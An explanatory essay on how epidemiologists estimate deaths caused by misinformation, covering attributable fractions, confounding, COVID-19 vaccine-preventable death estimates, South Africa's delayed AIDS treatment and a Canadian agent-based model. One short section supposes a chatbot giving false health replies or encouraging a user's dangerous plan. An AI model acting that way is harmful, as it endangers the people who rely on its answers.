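# Methods for attributing deaths and harms to misinformation and AI-generated content

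## What it means to say that misinformation caused a death

Misinformation is information that is false or misleading by the best evidence available at the time, regardless of intent. In July 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were plentiful in the United States but many Americans were refusing them, the US Surgeon General asked researchers to quantify the harm that health misinformation does. Jonathan Samet, dean of the Colorado School of Public Health, replied in *The COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) that epidemiologists already had a method, which they had developed in the 1950s to estimate how much lung cancer smoking causes.

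Researchers have since produced many such estimates, and they vary enormously. For the United States, *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* (2026) estimates at least 8 extra deaths over six months of 2021. Higgins, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion*, estimate 45,000 for that year. Commentators often quote a third figure, 234,000, alongside these. Some of this spread is ordinary error, but much of it arises because the researchers compared the real world with different hypothetical ones.

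### From a claim to a death

A false claim causes a death through a chain of events. Someone sees or hears the claim (exposure) and comes to believe it, or at least to doubt what they believed before. As a result, they delay or refuse an available vaccine (vaccine hesitancy), stop a treatment, or swallow something poisonous. They then become ill, or more seriously ill than they would otherwise have been, and die.

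Some people who see a false claim do not believe it, some who believe it do not act on it, and some who act on it come to no harm. *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a committee review from the US National Academies, concludes that misinformation has large and consistent effects on belief and much smaller ones on behaviour. One reason is that behaviour has other causes. For example, some people who want a vaccine remain unvaccinated because they cannot get to a clinic.

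The experimental evidence is also thinnest towards the end of the causal chain, where deaths occur. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis of 64 laboratory trials of health misinformation. About half found effects on things that come before behaviour, such as knowledge, attitudes and intentions, but none measured behaviour itself. Adams, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, examined 149 articles from eleven disciplines and judged the evidence that misinformation causes harmful behaviour to be weak, with correlation often treated as causation. Weak evidence does not rule out a real effect, but anyone who publishes a death toll has to deal with this gap in the evidence somehow.

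Methods start at different links in the causal chain between misinformation and death. Some researchers start from behaviour and count the deaths that followed a harmful choice or policy. Others start from belief, measured by surveys, or from exposure, which they multiply by a persuasive effect (the average change in belief, intention or behaviour that exposure causes). Epidemic models can cover the path from tweets to vaccinations to deaths in one set of equations. A coroner or a court starts from a death and works backwards. In every case, the links missing from the data have to be assumed or filled in with estimates borrowed from elsewhere.

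Researchers also have to decide which claims at the beginning of the chain count as misinformation. The committee's definition covers claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". Early in the pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread via surfaces, and later evidence moved it towards spread through the air. Under this definition, advice that matched the earlier consensus was mistaken but was not misinformation when people gave it, so any deaths it led to are not counted. The committee also left intent out of its definition, since intent belongs to the speaker and is hard to establish once many people have repeated a claim. It left harm out partly because researchers are trying to find out how much harm misinformation does.

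### Two worlds and a formula

Attributable deaths are the deaths that occurred minus the deaths that would have occurred in a chosen counterfactual, a world without the supposed cause. The attributable fraction is that difference divided by all deaths from the condition. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) illustrates this with Richard Doll's calculation for smoking in England and Wales. There were 11,189 lung cancer deaths, and Doll expected 1,875 if nobody had smoked, so 9,314 deaths, or 83% of the total, were attributable to smoking.

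Doll estimated the figure of 1,875 from a study that compared people with and without lung cancer, so it is only as reliable as that comparison. Estimates for misinformation have the same limitation. The actual deaths are more or less on record, and the dispute is over how many would have occurred without the misinformation, which also has to be estimated.

When a researcher knows how common an exposure is and how much more often exposed people die, a short formula gives the fraction. Let *p* be the share of the population exposed, and let *RR* be the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among the unexposed. If an unexposed person's risk is *r*, the average risk in the whole population is (1 − *p*)*r* + *p* × *RR* × *r*, which simplifies to *r*[1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)]. Without the exposure everyone's risk would be *r*. The excess is therefore *r* × *p*(*RR* − 1), and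 dividing it by the average risk gives:

Attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) / [1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)]

In a hypothetical country, 1,000 people die of a disease in a year, 20% of the population hold a false belief about its vaccine, and the believers die at three times the rate of everyone else. Then *p*(*RR* − 1) is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, and the fraction is 0.4/1.4, about 29%. The formula attributes 286 of the 1,000 deaths to the belief. If the believers die at only twice the rate of everyone else, the fraction is 0.2/1.2, about 17%, or 167 deaths.

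Both inputs depend on what counts as exposure. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that a researcher could report an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer by naming "being over 15" as the risk factor. More generally, the fraction rises whenever a researcher widens the definition, provided the people newly included have a higher risk than those still left out. A survey that counts anyone with a single doubtful belief about vaccines as misinformed will therefore tend to yield a higher death toll than one that counts only convinced opponents, even if both survey the same population. Yet as many as 85% of research papers give no explicit definition of health misinformation, according to Pope, Byrne and colleagues (2026) in *Defining Health Misinformation*.

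### Confounding and reverse causation

The formula also holds only if there is no confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both exposure and outcome and so makes them move together. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, a paper on the risks of shift work, states this condition before using the formula.

Suppose the false belief in the hypothetical country is that the vaccine causes infertility. People who distrust the government are more likely to believe this. They are also more likely to refuse a government-recommended vaccine whether or not they have heard the claim, and perhaps to put off going to hospital, so they would die at a higher rate even if nobody had ever made the claim. A researcher who compares believers with non-believers and finds a ratio of 3 has measured the combined effect of the claim and the distrust.

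The refusal may also have caused the belief, which is known as reverse causation. Suppose someone who is afraid of needles decides in January against the vaccine, looks in February for reasons that sound better than fear, finds the infertility claim and believes it, and in March reports that belief in a survey. Reverse causation is often a likely explanation in this field. The National Academies committee describes a loop in which people who hold a false belief seek out more information about it, meet new false claims and adopt those as well. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden, 2024), an early version of the tweets paper, allows for this by including in its causal model a path from hesitancy to exposure as well as one from exposure to hesitancy.

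Suppose better data show that the claim itself only doubles believers' risk and that distrust accounts for the rest. Believers still die at three times the rate of others, so they make up 429 of the 1,000 dead. For adjusted ratios, Mansournia and Altman recommend multiplying the share of exposed people among the dead by (1 − 1/*RR*), which here gives 0.429 × 0.5, or about 21%. Putting 2 into the earlier formula gives 17%, which is too low because it undercounts the believers among the dead. That figure would be right in a country where the ratio was 2 before adjustment.

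Real comparisons are seldom this simple. Samet, in the Colorado School of Public Health commentary, compared Vermont, where 67% of people were fully vaccinated, with Mississippi, where 34% were. COVID-19 mortality at the time was 0 per 100,000 in Vermont and 3.7 in Mississippi. He called the approach back-of-the-envelope and acknowledged that the two states differ in many other ways, which could explain some of the gap in mortality. *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* shows how much other differences can matter. It took a measure of low-credibility vaccine tweets from earlier work by Pierri and colleagues, who had found lower vaccination in counties with more of these tweets, and put it in a model of 855 US counties alongside factors such as education and Fox News viewership. In this larger model, the association was no longer significant. The answer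 can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the model, though the result doesn't show that the tweets were harmless, partly because the sample leaned towards large urban counties.

The National Academies committee cites a study in the Netherlands and the United States in which belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories predicted whether people got vaccinated over the following weeks or months. Because the researchers recorded the beliefs first, a simple version of reverse causation looks less likely, though some respondents may have decided whether to get vaccinated before the survey. Distrust could still have caused both the beliefs and the vaccination decisions.

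### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists often think of a death as the result of several conditions that are together enough to cause it, a model that *Unraveling Causality* traces to the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. Removing any one of those conditions would prevent the death, so the same death can be attributed to more than one of them. An attributable fraction is therefore not a share of deaths that belongs to one cause alone, even when confounding has been ruled out.

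Suppose 100 people with diabetes believed the infertility claim, went unvaccinated because of it and died of COVID-19. Each would have survived with the vaccine, and each would also have survived the infection without diabetes. The claim then accounts for all 100 deaths, and so does diabetes, for a total of 200%. Both figures are correct, but adding them counts each death twice. Mansournia and Altman therefore expect the fraction for two exposures taken jointly to be smaller than the sum of the separate fractions.

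Samet suggested that researchers can divide the excess deaths from non-vaccination among causes such as misinformation, but this is difficult when one death has several causes. A person may have refused vaccination because of both a false claim and a distrust that made the claim believable, and Levine's view is that assigning such a case to one cause over the other is often arbitrary. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives weights to combinations of causes so that the shares add up to 100%. Ordinary attributable fractions need not add up to 100%, so even if misinformation caused 30% of the deaths, distrust, poor access to clinics and partisan politics could each have caused 30%, 60% or 90% of the same deaths.

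### Three questions that people run together

A bereaved family or a court wants to know whether misinformation caused a particular death. That question concerns one person's history, and population figures are only loosely relevant to it. In the hypothetical country, with a true ratio of 3, the formula attributes 286 of the 429 deaths among believers to misinformation but does not show which 286. For any one of the 429, it can support at most a probability that misinformation was the cause.

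The number of deaths that misinformation caused in a population need not equal the total of the individual cases. Consider a frail woman who refuses the vaccine because of a false claim and dies of COVID-19 in August. Had she taken it, she would have caught the virus in November and died anyway. The claim shortened her life, and in that sense caused her death in August. But if we estimate the year's toll by subtracting the deaths that would have occurred without the claim from those that did occur, she drops out, because she dies that year either way. Levine, drawing on work by the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, separates the excess cases, which this subtraction captures, from all the cases in which the exposure played a part, and warns that the attributable fraction will usually be far below the share of cases in which it did.

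A regulator or a platform needs to know how many fewer deaths there would be if one source of misinformation disappeared. According to Levine, an attributable fraction predicts the benefit of removing an exposure only if some intervention can bring the exposed people's risk down to that of the unexposed while changing nothing else. In her example, diet, gene therapy and liposuction might all reduce obesity in a population, with very different results for mortality. Deleting a false post, persuading a believer and replacing a distrusted official are likewise different interventions. If a platform deletes the posts, some of its users will hear the same claim from television or relatives.

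Removing a false belief completely is rarely possible. For partial reductions, Mansournia and Altman point to the generalised impact fraction. If a campaign in the hypothetical country cut the share of believers from 20% to 10%, and the former believers' risk fell to that of everyone else, deaths would drop by 0.2/1.4, or about 14%. The campaign would save 143 lives, but a minister relying on the attributable fraction might have expected it to save 286.

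KFF, a US health-policy organisation, estimated in *COVID-19 preventable mortality* that 234,000 deaths between June 2021 and March 2022 could have been prevented if adults had received a primary series of vaccinations. The estimate does not measure how many of those deaths were due to misinformation. Lynas (2022), in *Vaccines could have prevented nearly a quarter-million US COVID-19 deaths, study finds*, nonetheless took the number as a sign that antivaccine misinformation on social media had had a devastating effect. That may be right, but the estimate also includes deaths among people who could not easily get a dose and people who would have refused one regardless. The tweets paper is much narrower in scope, since its 8 deaths concern the content of a single platform.

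### Public AI content and private replies

AI systems can enter the causal chain in two places. In the first, someone uses one to make a post, an image or a video and then publishes it. As with most public content, strangers can see this material, researchers can collect it, and the platform can count its views. Evidence of its provenance, meaning how someone made it and with what tool, is harder to find. Without that evidence, a researcher may know that a false video reached a million people but not whether to attribute it to AI.

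A chatbot's reply goes only to the person who asked. If a transcript survives, the source of a claim is usually easy to identify, but there is no public audience to measure, and often only the user and the company have a record of what the chatbot wrote. Reverse causation is also a greater concern, because a person who asks about stopping a medicine may already have half decided to stop. A false reply counts as misinformation even though nobody set out to deceive, because the definition does not require intent. A reply can also do harm without saying anything false, for instance by encouraging a dangerous plan. A death that follows such a reply would belong in a count of chatbot harms, but not in a count of deaths from misinformation.

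For both AI-generated content and chatbots, the counterfactual depends on what people would have seen or whom they would have asked instead. Without an AI-generated video, people might have seen a hand-made one with the same claim. Without a chatbot, they might have used a search engine, asked a doctor or a friend with worse advice, or asked nobody. The number of attributable deaths changes with the alternative.

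## Counting the deaths caused by a harmful choice or policy

Most estimates of deaths from misinformation start by counting the people who died because they went unvaccinated, missed a treatment or took a harmful drug, whatever the reason. Researchers then ask why those people did so. They work in this order because health agencies often know whether someone who died of COVID-19 had received a vaccine, but have no record of what that person believed. The first count also sets a rough ceiling on the number of deaths that misinformation could have caused. If 1,000 people died because they went unvaccinated, false claims about the vaccine cannot have caused 2,000 deaths by discouraging vaccination.

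### Deaths that COVID-19 vaccination would have prevented

Science Feedback's fact-checking review, *Complete vaccine coverage in the U.S. could have prevented almost a quarter*, explains how KFF calculated its figure of 234,000 preventable US deaths. Twenty-five jurisdictions, home to 66% of the US population, reported COVID-19 deaths by vaccination status. KFF scaled these counts up to the whole country, which gave 270,000 deaths among unvaccinated adults between June 2021 and March 2022. It then multiplied by the vaccines' effectiveness against death, the proportion by which vaccination lowers the risk, using 91% for 2021 and 79% for the first three months of 2022, when Omicron was spreading. The resulting 234,000 deaths were 60% of the 389,000 adult COVID-19 deaths in the period.

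This is the formula that Mansournia and Altman recommend for adjusted ratios, in different notation. Effectiveness equals 1 − 1/*RR*, where *RR* is the relative risk for unvaccinated compared with vaccinated people. An effectiveness of 91% therefore corresponds to an *RR* of about 11, and 79% to about 5. Unvaccinated adults made up 69% of the dead, and 69% times an average effectiveness of about 87% gives 60%.

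Several inputs are approximations. The 79% comes from a study of patients who died in hospital or needed a ventilator, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had no figure for death alone. Around one person in ten was partially vaccinated, and KFF split the deaths in this group evenly between the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. KFF also left out boosters, and including them would probably have raised the total. Science Feedback judged these assumptions reasonable and unlikely to distort the result much.

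A second estimate uses death rates instead of a vaccine effectiveness figure taken from another source. Jia, Hanage and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States*, took data from 30 jurisdictions and, for each week and age group, subtracted the death rate of vaccinated people from that of unvaccinated people. They multiplied the difference by the number of unvaccinated people and extrapolated to the whole country. The total was 232,000 deaths over 15 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 214,000 to 250,000. KFF's total is almost the same but covers only ten months. Up to the end of April 2022, the method used by Jia and colleagues gives about 220,000 deaths, so the two estimates roughly agree, though less closely than their totals do.

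In *Estimating Vaccine-Preventable COVID-19 Deaths Among Adults Under Counterfactual Vaccination Scenarios*, Zhong, Glazer and colleagues (2023), researchers at Microsoft and Brown University, estimated how many deaths could have been prevented if the vaccination campaign had never slowed down. They assumed that each state kept up the pace of its peak vaccination week until it had vaccinated a target share of adults. They then applied the state's actual death rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people to this hypothetical population, in which more people were vaccinated. The United States reported 641,305 adult COVID-19 deaths between January 2021 and April 2022. The number of preventable deaths in the model depends heavily on the target, and more so in some states than in others.

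| Share of adults vaccinated | Preventable deaths, US | Vermont | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 318,979 (50%) | 287 (58%) | 3,302 (43%) |
| 90% | 225,424 (35%) | 137 (28%) | 2,795 (37%) |
| 85% | 177,998 (28%) | 63 (13%) | 2,509 (33%) |

Lowering the vaccination target from 100% to 85% of adults cuts the national estimate of preventable deaths by 44%. The estimate falls by 78% in Vermont, where most adults got vaccinated anyway, because nearly all of the state's preventable deaths depend on assuming that the few remaining adults did too. It falls by only 24% in Mississippi. No large population vaccinates every adult, so the 100% scenario is an upper limit and a poor guide to what a better campaign could have achieved.

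The gap between 234,000 and 319,000 has no single agreed explanation. Cynthia Cox, a co-author of the KFF analysis, suggested in Michigan Public's *This is how many lives could have been saved with COVID vaccinations* (2022) that the higher figure includes people whose protection had waned and who had not had a booster. But in their published paper, Zhong and colleagues describe a two-dose model and list waning immunity among the things they had no data on. Part of the difference arises because the higher figure covers a longer period. Jia and colleagues point out that both methods give about 20,000 preventable deaths a month, but they average the 319,000 over all 16 months from January 2021, and the model behind that figure counts no deaths as preventable in a state until that state's vaccination rate has peaked. Nationally, the peak came in mid-April 2021, and the average over the remaining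 months is about 25,000.

All three calculations leave out deaths among people infected by the unvaccinated, so the ceiling is only a rough one. Adding those deaths would require a model of how the epidemic would have developed with more people vaccinated, and Jia and colleagues did not think the data were good enough to build one.

### The healthy vaccinee effect

These totals also rest on the assumption that unvaccinated people would have died at the same rate as vaccinated people if they had taken the vaccine. This may not hold, because people who get vaccinated tend to be healthier already, partly because those who are very frail or close to death often don't get vaccinated. Epidemiologists call this form of confounding the healthy vaccinee effect, and it makes a vaccine look more protective than it is.

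Researchers can detect the effect with a negative control outcome, which is an outcome the vaccine should not influence, such as cancer deaths for a COVID-19 vaccine. If vaccinated people die less often than unvaccinated people from causes other than COVID-19, the two groups must differ in some way besides vaccination.

Lyth, Spreco and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines*, using data on 245,696 people aged 65 and over in southeast Sweden during the winter of 2024–25. After adjustment for age, sex, country of birth and existing illnesses, people who had taken that season's vaccine died from any cause at 0.43 times the rate of those who had not. COVID-19 was far too rare to explain the difference: 4,822 people died, but only 519 went into hospital with the disease, and removing those 519 from the data hardly changed the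 ratio.

The ratio was 0.34 in the first 90 days and 0.60 afterwards, which fits the idea that many of the unvaccinated missed their doses because they were already near death in the autumn. The gap was also widest among people who had taken the previous year's updated vaccine. Someone who accepts a dose one year and misses it the next may well have become too ill to get it.

A vaccine can still be protective when all-cause mortality differs greatly between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. When Lyth and colleagues simulated a population with a weaker healthy vaccinee effect, the estimated effectiveness against COVID-19 hospitalisation fell from 75% to 69%, and adjusting for existing illnesses raised it most of the way back to 75%.

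A similar bias would lower the American totals, but not drastically. Suppose that unvaccinated Americans were frail enough that, even if vaccinated, they would have died of COVID-19 at twice the rate of Americans who did get vaccinated. With an apparent effectiveness of 91%, vaccinated people die at 9% of the unvaccinated rate. The unvaccinated would then have died at 18% of that rate if vaccinated, so the vaccine would have prevented 82% of their deaths. The same adjustment would lower the 79% for early 2022 to 58%. Applied to KFF's 270,000 deaths, these percentages give roughly 198,000 preventable deaths instead of 234,000. The factor of two is only an illustration, since elderly Swedes deciding about a repeat dose in 2024 are not a good proxy for American adults deciding about a first dose in 2021.

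A check of this kind on the American data would have to use deaths from causes other than COVID-19, because the disease killed so many people in 2021 that an effective vaccine would itself have lowered all-cause mortality. Even then, the check would miss some confounding. Cox told Michigan Public that states with low vaccination rates also used masks and distancing less, so their unvaccinated residents may have died more often partly because they were exposed to the virus more often. That greater exposure would hardly affect deaths from cancer or heart disease. Jia and colleagues could not adjust for these precautions or for previous infections, which would have given some unvaccinated people immunity and so made the vaccine look less protective than it was.

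### South Africa's delayed treatment programme

The best-known count of deaths from a policy built on false claims concerns South Africa. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki said that zidovudine, an antiretroviral drug used against HIV, was toxic and that his government would not provide it. He later questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. His government restricted nevirapine, which reduces transmission from mother to baby, even though the manufacturer supplied it free. It also obstructed grants from the Global Fund, an international financing body. The public treatment programme began only in 2004.

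Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared actual treatment coverage with the coverage they considered feasible. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the difference between the two coverage rates. Where records gave coverage only as "less than" some figure, they used that figure.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated | Could have been treated | Lives lost |
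|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The last column adds up to 334,300. A "life lost" here is a patient who died without the drugs. The drugs would have given these patients an average of 6.7 more years each, or about 2.2 million years in total. According to a separate calculation, about 35,000 babies acquired HIV because the government did not provide nevirapine in time.

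The estimate depends almost entirely on the treatment coverage assumed in the fourth column. Chigwedere and colleagues justified it by the fall in drug prices, new money from international donors, and the record of two neighbours with similar epidemics and resources per head. By 2005 Botswana was treating 85% of those in need and Namibia 71%, so a maximum of 50% for South Africa looks cautious. But Botswana launched its national programme only in December 2001, which makes the coverage assumed for 2000 and 2001 harder to defend, though those years contribute just 24,300 of the deaths. Using the same data on deaths and treatment, the researchers got a total of 226,800 when they lowered the maximum to 40% and 503,300 when they raised it to 70%.

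*AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa* (Nattrass, 2008) compares the rest of the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy and provided the drugs. Nattrass estimated that 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections could have been prevented between 1999 and 2007 if the rest of South Africa had kept pace with the province. In *Lost benefit of ARVs in South Africa*, Nathan Geffen of the Treatment Action Campaign, which had pressed the government to provide the drugs, reports that neither team knew of the other's work. He takes the similar totals as a reason for more confidence. They do support the order of magnitude, but Nattrass's figure covers nine years instead of six, and in the scenario Geffen describes, treatment coverage reaches 65% by 2007. A longer period with higher coverage would normally yield a higher total, so her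 model must attribute fewer deaths to each year of delay.

Either alternative may overestimate what the other provinces could have done. After the government finally approved a treatment plan in 2003, it spent $313 million less than it had budgeted over five years. According to *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* (Gow, 2009), this was mainly because provinces could not reorganise their health services in time or hire enough staff. The plan called for 22,500 new health workers. A government that accepted the science in 1999 would have met some of the same obstacles, but would have had several more years to deal with them.

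The count of AIDS deaths is uncertain too. In *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, Johnson, May and colleagues (2017) fitted a model of the epidemic to both South Africa's death registrations and HIV infection surveys. In this model, adult HIV deaths peaked at 231,000 in 2006, whereas the earlier calculation used a United Nations figure of 320,000 AIDS deaths for 2005. The newer figure is lower partly because it leaves out children. Even so, using 231,000 in the 2005 row would cut that year's lost lives from 86,400 to about 62,000. Johnson and colleagues found that their model also produced too many deaths when fitted to the infection surveys alone, as most earlier models had been.

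In the same model, treatment averted 1.72 million adult deaths from 2000 to 2014, compared with a world without the drugs. In a best case it would have averted 2.20 million, so slow provision led to about 480,000 deaths. This is a different quantity from the 334,300, not a rival estimate. The best case assumes that South Africa adopted each World Health Organization guideline as soon as it appeared, beginning in 2004, and that diagnosed patients started treatment on average six months after they became eligible. The 480,000 therefore leaves out most of the harm done before 2004 and includes delays that continued after Mbeki left office in 2008. Johnson and colleagues also found that until 2005 most adults who died of HIV had never received a diagnosis, so a larger supply of drugs would not have saved them unless the country had also tested far more people.

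Even so, deaths are much easier to attribute in the South African case than in American vaccine refusal. A small number of people made the decisions and gave their reasons in public. Cost cannot fully explain why they refused free nevirapine or blocked a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal. Patients who wanted treatment from public clinics could not get it, so the estimate doesn't depend on how many of them believed the president. Botswana, Namibia and the Western Cape show roughly what happens when a government acts on the accepted science. Vaccine refusal consists of millions of private decisions made for mixed reasons, and false claims about vaccines reached every American state, so none can serve as a comparison.

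The estimates cover only this easier part of the harm. South Africa's health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, promoted garlic, beetroot and lemon juice as alternatives to the drugs, and some patients may have stopped or refused treatment as a result. As Geffen notes, neither study counted deaths from such promotion. Counting them would have required finding out what patients believed and whether they acted on it, which is the same problem American researchers face.

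### The retracted hydroxychloroquine estimate

During the first wave of COVID-19, many hospitals gave patients the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine without evidence that it helped. A later meta-analysis of randomised trials associated it with an 11% increase in mortality. *Deaths induced by compassionate use of hydroxychloroquine during the first COVID-19 wave* (2024) estimated that the drug caused 16,990 deaths by combining that 11% with the number of hospital patients, the share who received the drug and the death rate among hospital patients.

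Suppose 100,000 patients enter hospital, half of them receive the drug, and 20% of those die. That is 10,000 deaths among treated patients, and a relative risk of 1.11 attributes about 990 of them to the drug. If only a quarter of the patients received it, the figure halves. With half the patients still treated, but a true increase in risk of 2% instead of 11%, the figure falls to about 200. Estimates based on small relative risks are much more sensitive to errors in the relative risk than the vaccine calculations are. Cutting the relative risk of going unvaccinated from 11 to 5.5 lowers the preventable share of deaths only from 91% to 82%.

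The first problem was with the Belgian data. Critics wrote to the journal that the paper had miscalculated them, and the journal published its *Retraction notice to 'Deaths induced by compassionate use of hydroxychloroquine'* in August 2024. The 11% figure was also questionable. Belgium recommended a total dose of 2,400 milligrams, while some hospitals and trials elsewhere used up to four times as much, and an average from trials may not apply to patients on a much lower dose. The retraction leaves no sound estimate of how many people the drug killed, but the trial evidence against the drug did not depend on the retracted paper.

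Even a sound total would have counted all deaths caused by prescribing the drug, whether or not misinformation led to the prescription. Some doctors prescribed it because they had heard exaggerated claims for it, and others because they had nothing better to offer in the spring of 2020. To work out how many of the deaths were due to misinformation, researchers would also have had to estimate how often doctors would have prescribed the drug without those claims.

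### Who is in the total

The same step is missing from the vaccine totals. Lynas blamed antivaccine campaigners for the American deaths, then applied the American share of 60% to the world's COVID-19 deaths since May 2021, which gives 800,000. This extends the same reasoning to countries where many people could not get a vaccine.

Access was a problem in parts of the United States too. West Virginia won praise for starting its vaccination campaign quickly, but ended up among the states with the most preventable deaths per head. Thomas Tsai, who co-wrote the Brown and Microsoft analysis, told Michigan Public that the state had lacked the resources to keep the effort going. He also called the pattern of deaths across the country "a map of trust". Some of that distrust existed before any claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

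Other people declined the vaccine for reasons that were not obviously based on falsehoods. Toni Young, who runs a public health outreach group in West Virginia, described residents who felt they didn't need the vaccine because others had taken it, and younger people who had watched their friends catch the virus and survive. A healthy 25-year-old who declined because he knew his risk of death was small was not misinformed, but the total still includes him if he died.

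The useful comparison is therefore with the vaccination rate that the United States would have reached without the false claims, which was surely below 100%. If that rate was 85%, the toll would be about 178,000 deaths under the model by Zhong and colleagues. If it was only a little above the actual rate, the toll would be far smaller. Death records cannot show which of these rates is closer to the truth, so researchers have used surveys to estimate how many people refused vaccination because they believed something false.

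## Modelling deaths from surveys of false belief

If a survey finds that half of the people unvaccinated against a disease hold a false belief about it, a researcher can simulate a country in which that half accept the vaccine and count how many fewer people die. The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) gives a detailed example. The council, a non-profit that assesses scientific evidence for policymakers, appointed a panel of 13 experts, who found little research that directly attributed specific harms to misinformation and so commissioned their own model. The model attributes about 2,800 Canadian deaths in nine months of 2021, or 35% of all COVID-19 deaths in that period, to the belief that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated.

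### The simulated population

The model is agent-based, meaning it simulates individuals, called agents. One million agents represent Canadians aged 12 and over. Each has an age, sex, province, vaccination status and degree of willingness to get vaccinated, with these traits distributed as in the real population. The simulation runs from 1 March to 30 November 2021. Each week, every agent has some chance of catching COVID-19. The modellers derived this chance from reported cases, and it is lower for vaccinated agents. Infected agents stay at home, go to hospital or enter intensive care, and then recover or die. The modellers scaled the results up to the whole country.

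The modellers first ran a baseline to reproduce what had happened, with agents getting vaccinated at the rates reported for their age group and province. About 85% of the population was willing to be vaccinated, according to a Statistics Canada survey. The modellers split the rest evenly between people who were reluctant and people who refused, following an August 2021 poll by the firm Abacus Data. Its chairman, Bruce Anderson, reported in *Typical vaccine hesitant person is a 42-year-old Ontario woman who votes Liberal* (Maclean's, 2021) that about 7% of adults, or 2.1 million people, wanted to wait or thought they could be persuaded, and another 7% refused.

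The same poll supplied the figures for false belief. In the panel's version of the data, 34% of reluctant people and 73% of refusers agreed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, and 66% and 85% respectively agreed that vaccines cause many problems that are covered up.

The panel then compared the baseline with three hypothetical scenarios. In "No Hoax", everyone who agreed with the first statement becomes willing to get vaccinated. In "No Cover-Up", everyone who agreed with the second statement does, and in "Full Vaccine Acceptance", the whole population is willing.

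| | People vaccinated | Cases | Hospitalisations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29,157,000 | 915,000 | 46,000 | 7,900 |
| No Hoax | 2,350,000 more | 198,000 fewer | 13,000 fewer | 2,800 fewer |
| No Cover-Up | 3,233,000 more | 230,000 fewer | 16,000 fewer | 2,900 fewer |
| Full Vaccine Acceptance | 4,328,000 more | 263,000 fewer | 18,000 fewer | 3,000 fewer |

The extra vaccinations follow almost directly from the poll. The two groups are the same size, so the share of all hesitant people who held the hoax belief is the average of 34% and 73%, or about 54%. Multiplying 4.33 million by 54% gives 2.34 million. The deaths in the first two scenarios can't be added together, because many people held both beliefs. At least 58% of refusers must have held both.

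### Why the first scenario averts almost as many deaths as the last

The No Hoax scenario has 54% as many extra vaccinations as the Full Vaccine Acceptance scenario but averts 93% as many deaths. The Council of Canadian Academies panel attributes this mainly to timing. In the scenarios, many people get their doses much earlier than they did in reality, and the oldest get them first, so the people most at risk are already protected when the autumn wave arrives.

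This is probably right, but it leaves open whose vaccinations came earlier. The model applies the same rate of hoax belief to hesitant people of all ages because data by age were lacking. No Hoax should therefore convert about 54% of the hesitant people over 80, and if only their vaccinations mattered, it should avert about 54% of the deaths that Full Vaccine Acceptance averts. In the model, it averts 93%, so the two scenarios must share some other benefit.

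The most likely candidate is the vaccination schedule. In the baseline, agents are vaccinated at the pace Canadians actually were. In all three scenarios, every willing agent, including those who never held a false belief, gets a dose as soon as one is available. The panel notes that the three scenarios are identical until mid-July because willing people were still waiting for doses. The extra doses in those months come from appointments that people over 70 had left unfilled. The panel attributes unused doses partly to hesitancy and partly to logistics, and ending a false belief would not have fixed the logistics.

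Some willing people also delayed vaccination. In late August 2021, 18% of eligible Canadians had not had a first dose, almost twice the share expected from people's stated intentions, according to the COVID-19 Immunity Task Force's *Survey offers new insight into which Canadians do not intend to get vaccinated*. Some of them had meant to get the vaccine but had not got round to it, whereas in the scenarios they get it promptly.

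The published totals allow a rough guess at how much the faster schedule matters. Full Vaccine Acceptance has almost 2 million more people vaccinated than No Hoax and 200 more deaths averted, or about one for every 10,000 additional people vaccinated. At that rate, the 2.35 million vaccinations in No Hoax would avert only about 240 deaths, and the faster schedule would account for the other 2,560. This estimate extrapolates from rounded numbers. Each agent also represents more than 30 people, so the difference of 200 deaths is about six agents in a run, although the published figures are averages. A fourth scenario that speeded up the schedule but left beliefs unchanged would show the schedule's effect directly.

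### Belief as a cause or a justification

The model also assumes that everyone who held the false belief would otherwise have accepted a vaccine at the first opportunity. The panel acknowledges in an appendix that the model assumes this causal effect and does not establish it. The hypothetical example below shows how the estimate of 2,800 deaths changes if only some of the believers would have accepted. It ignores the scheduling problem and treats the attributed deaths as proportional to the number of missed vaccinations.

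| Believers who would otherwise have accepted | Extra vaccinations | Deaths due to the belief |
|---|---|---|
| All (the model's assumption) | 2,350,000 | 2,800 |
| Half | 1,175,000 | 1,400 |
| A tenth | 235,000 | 280 |

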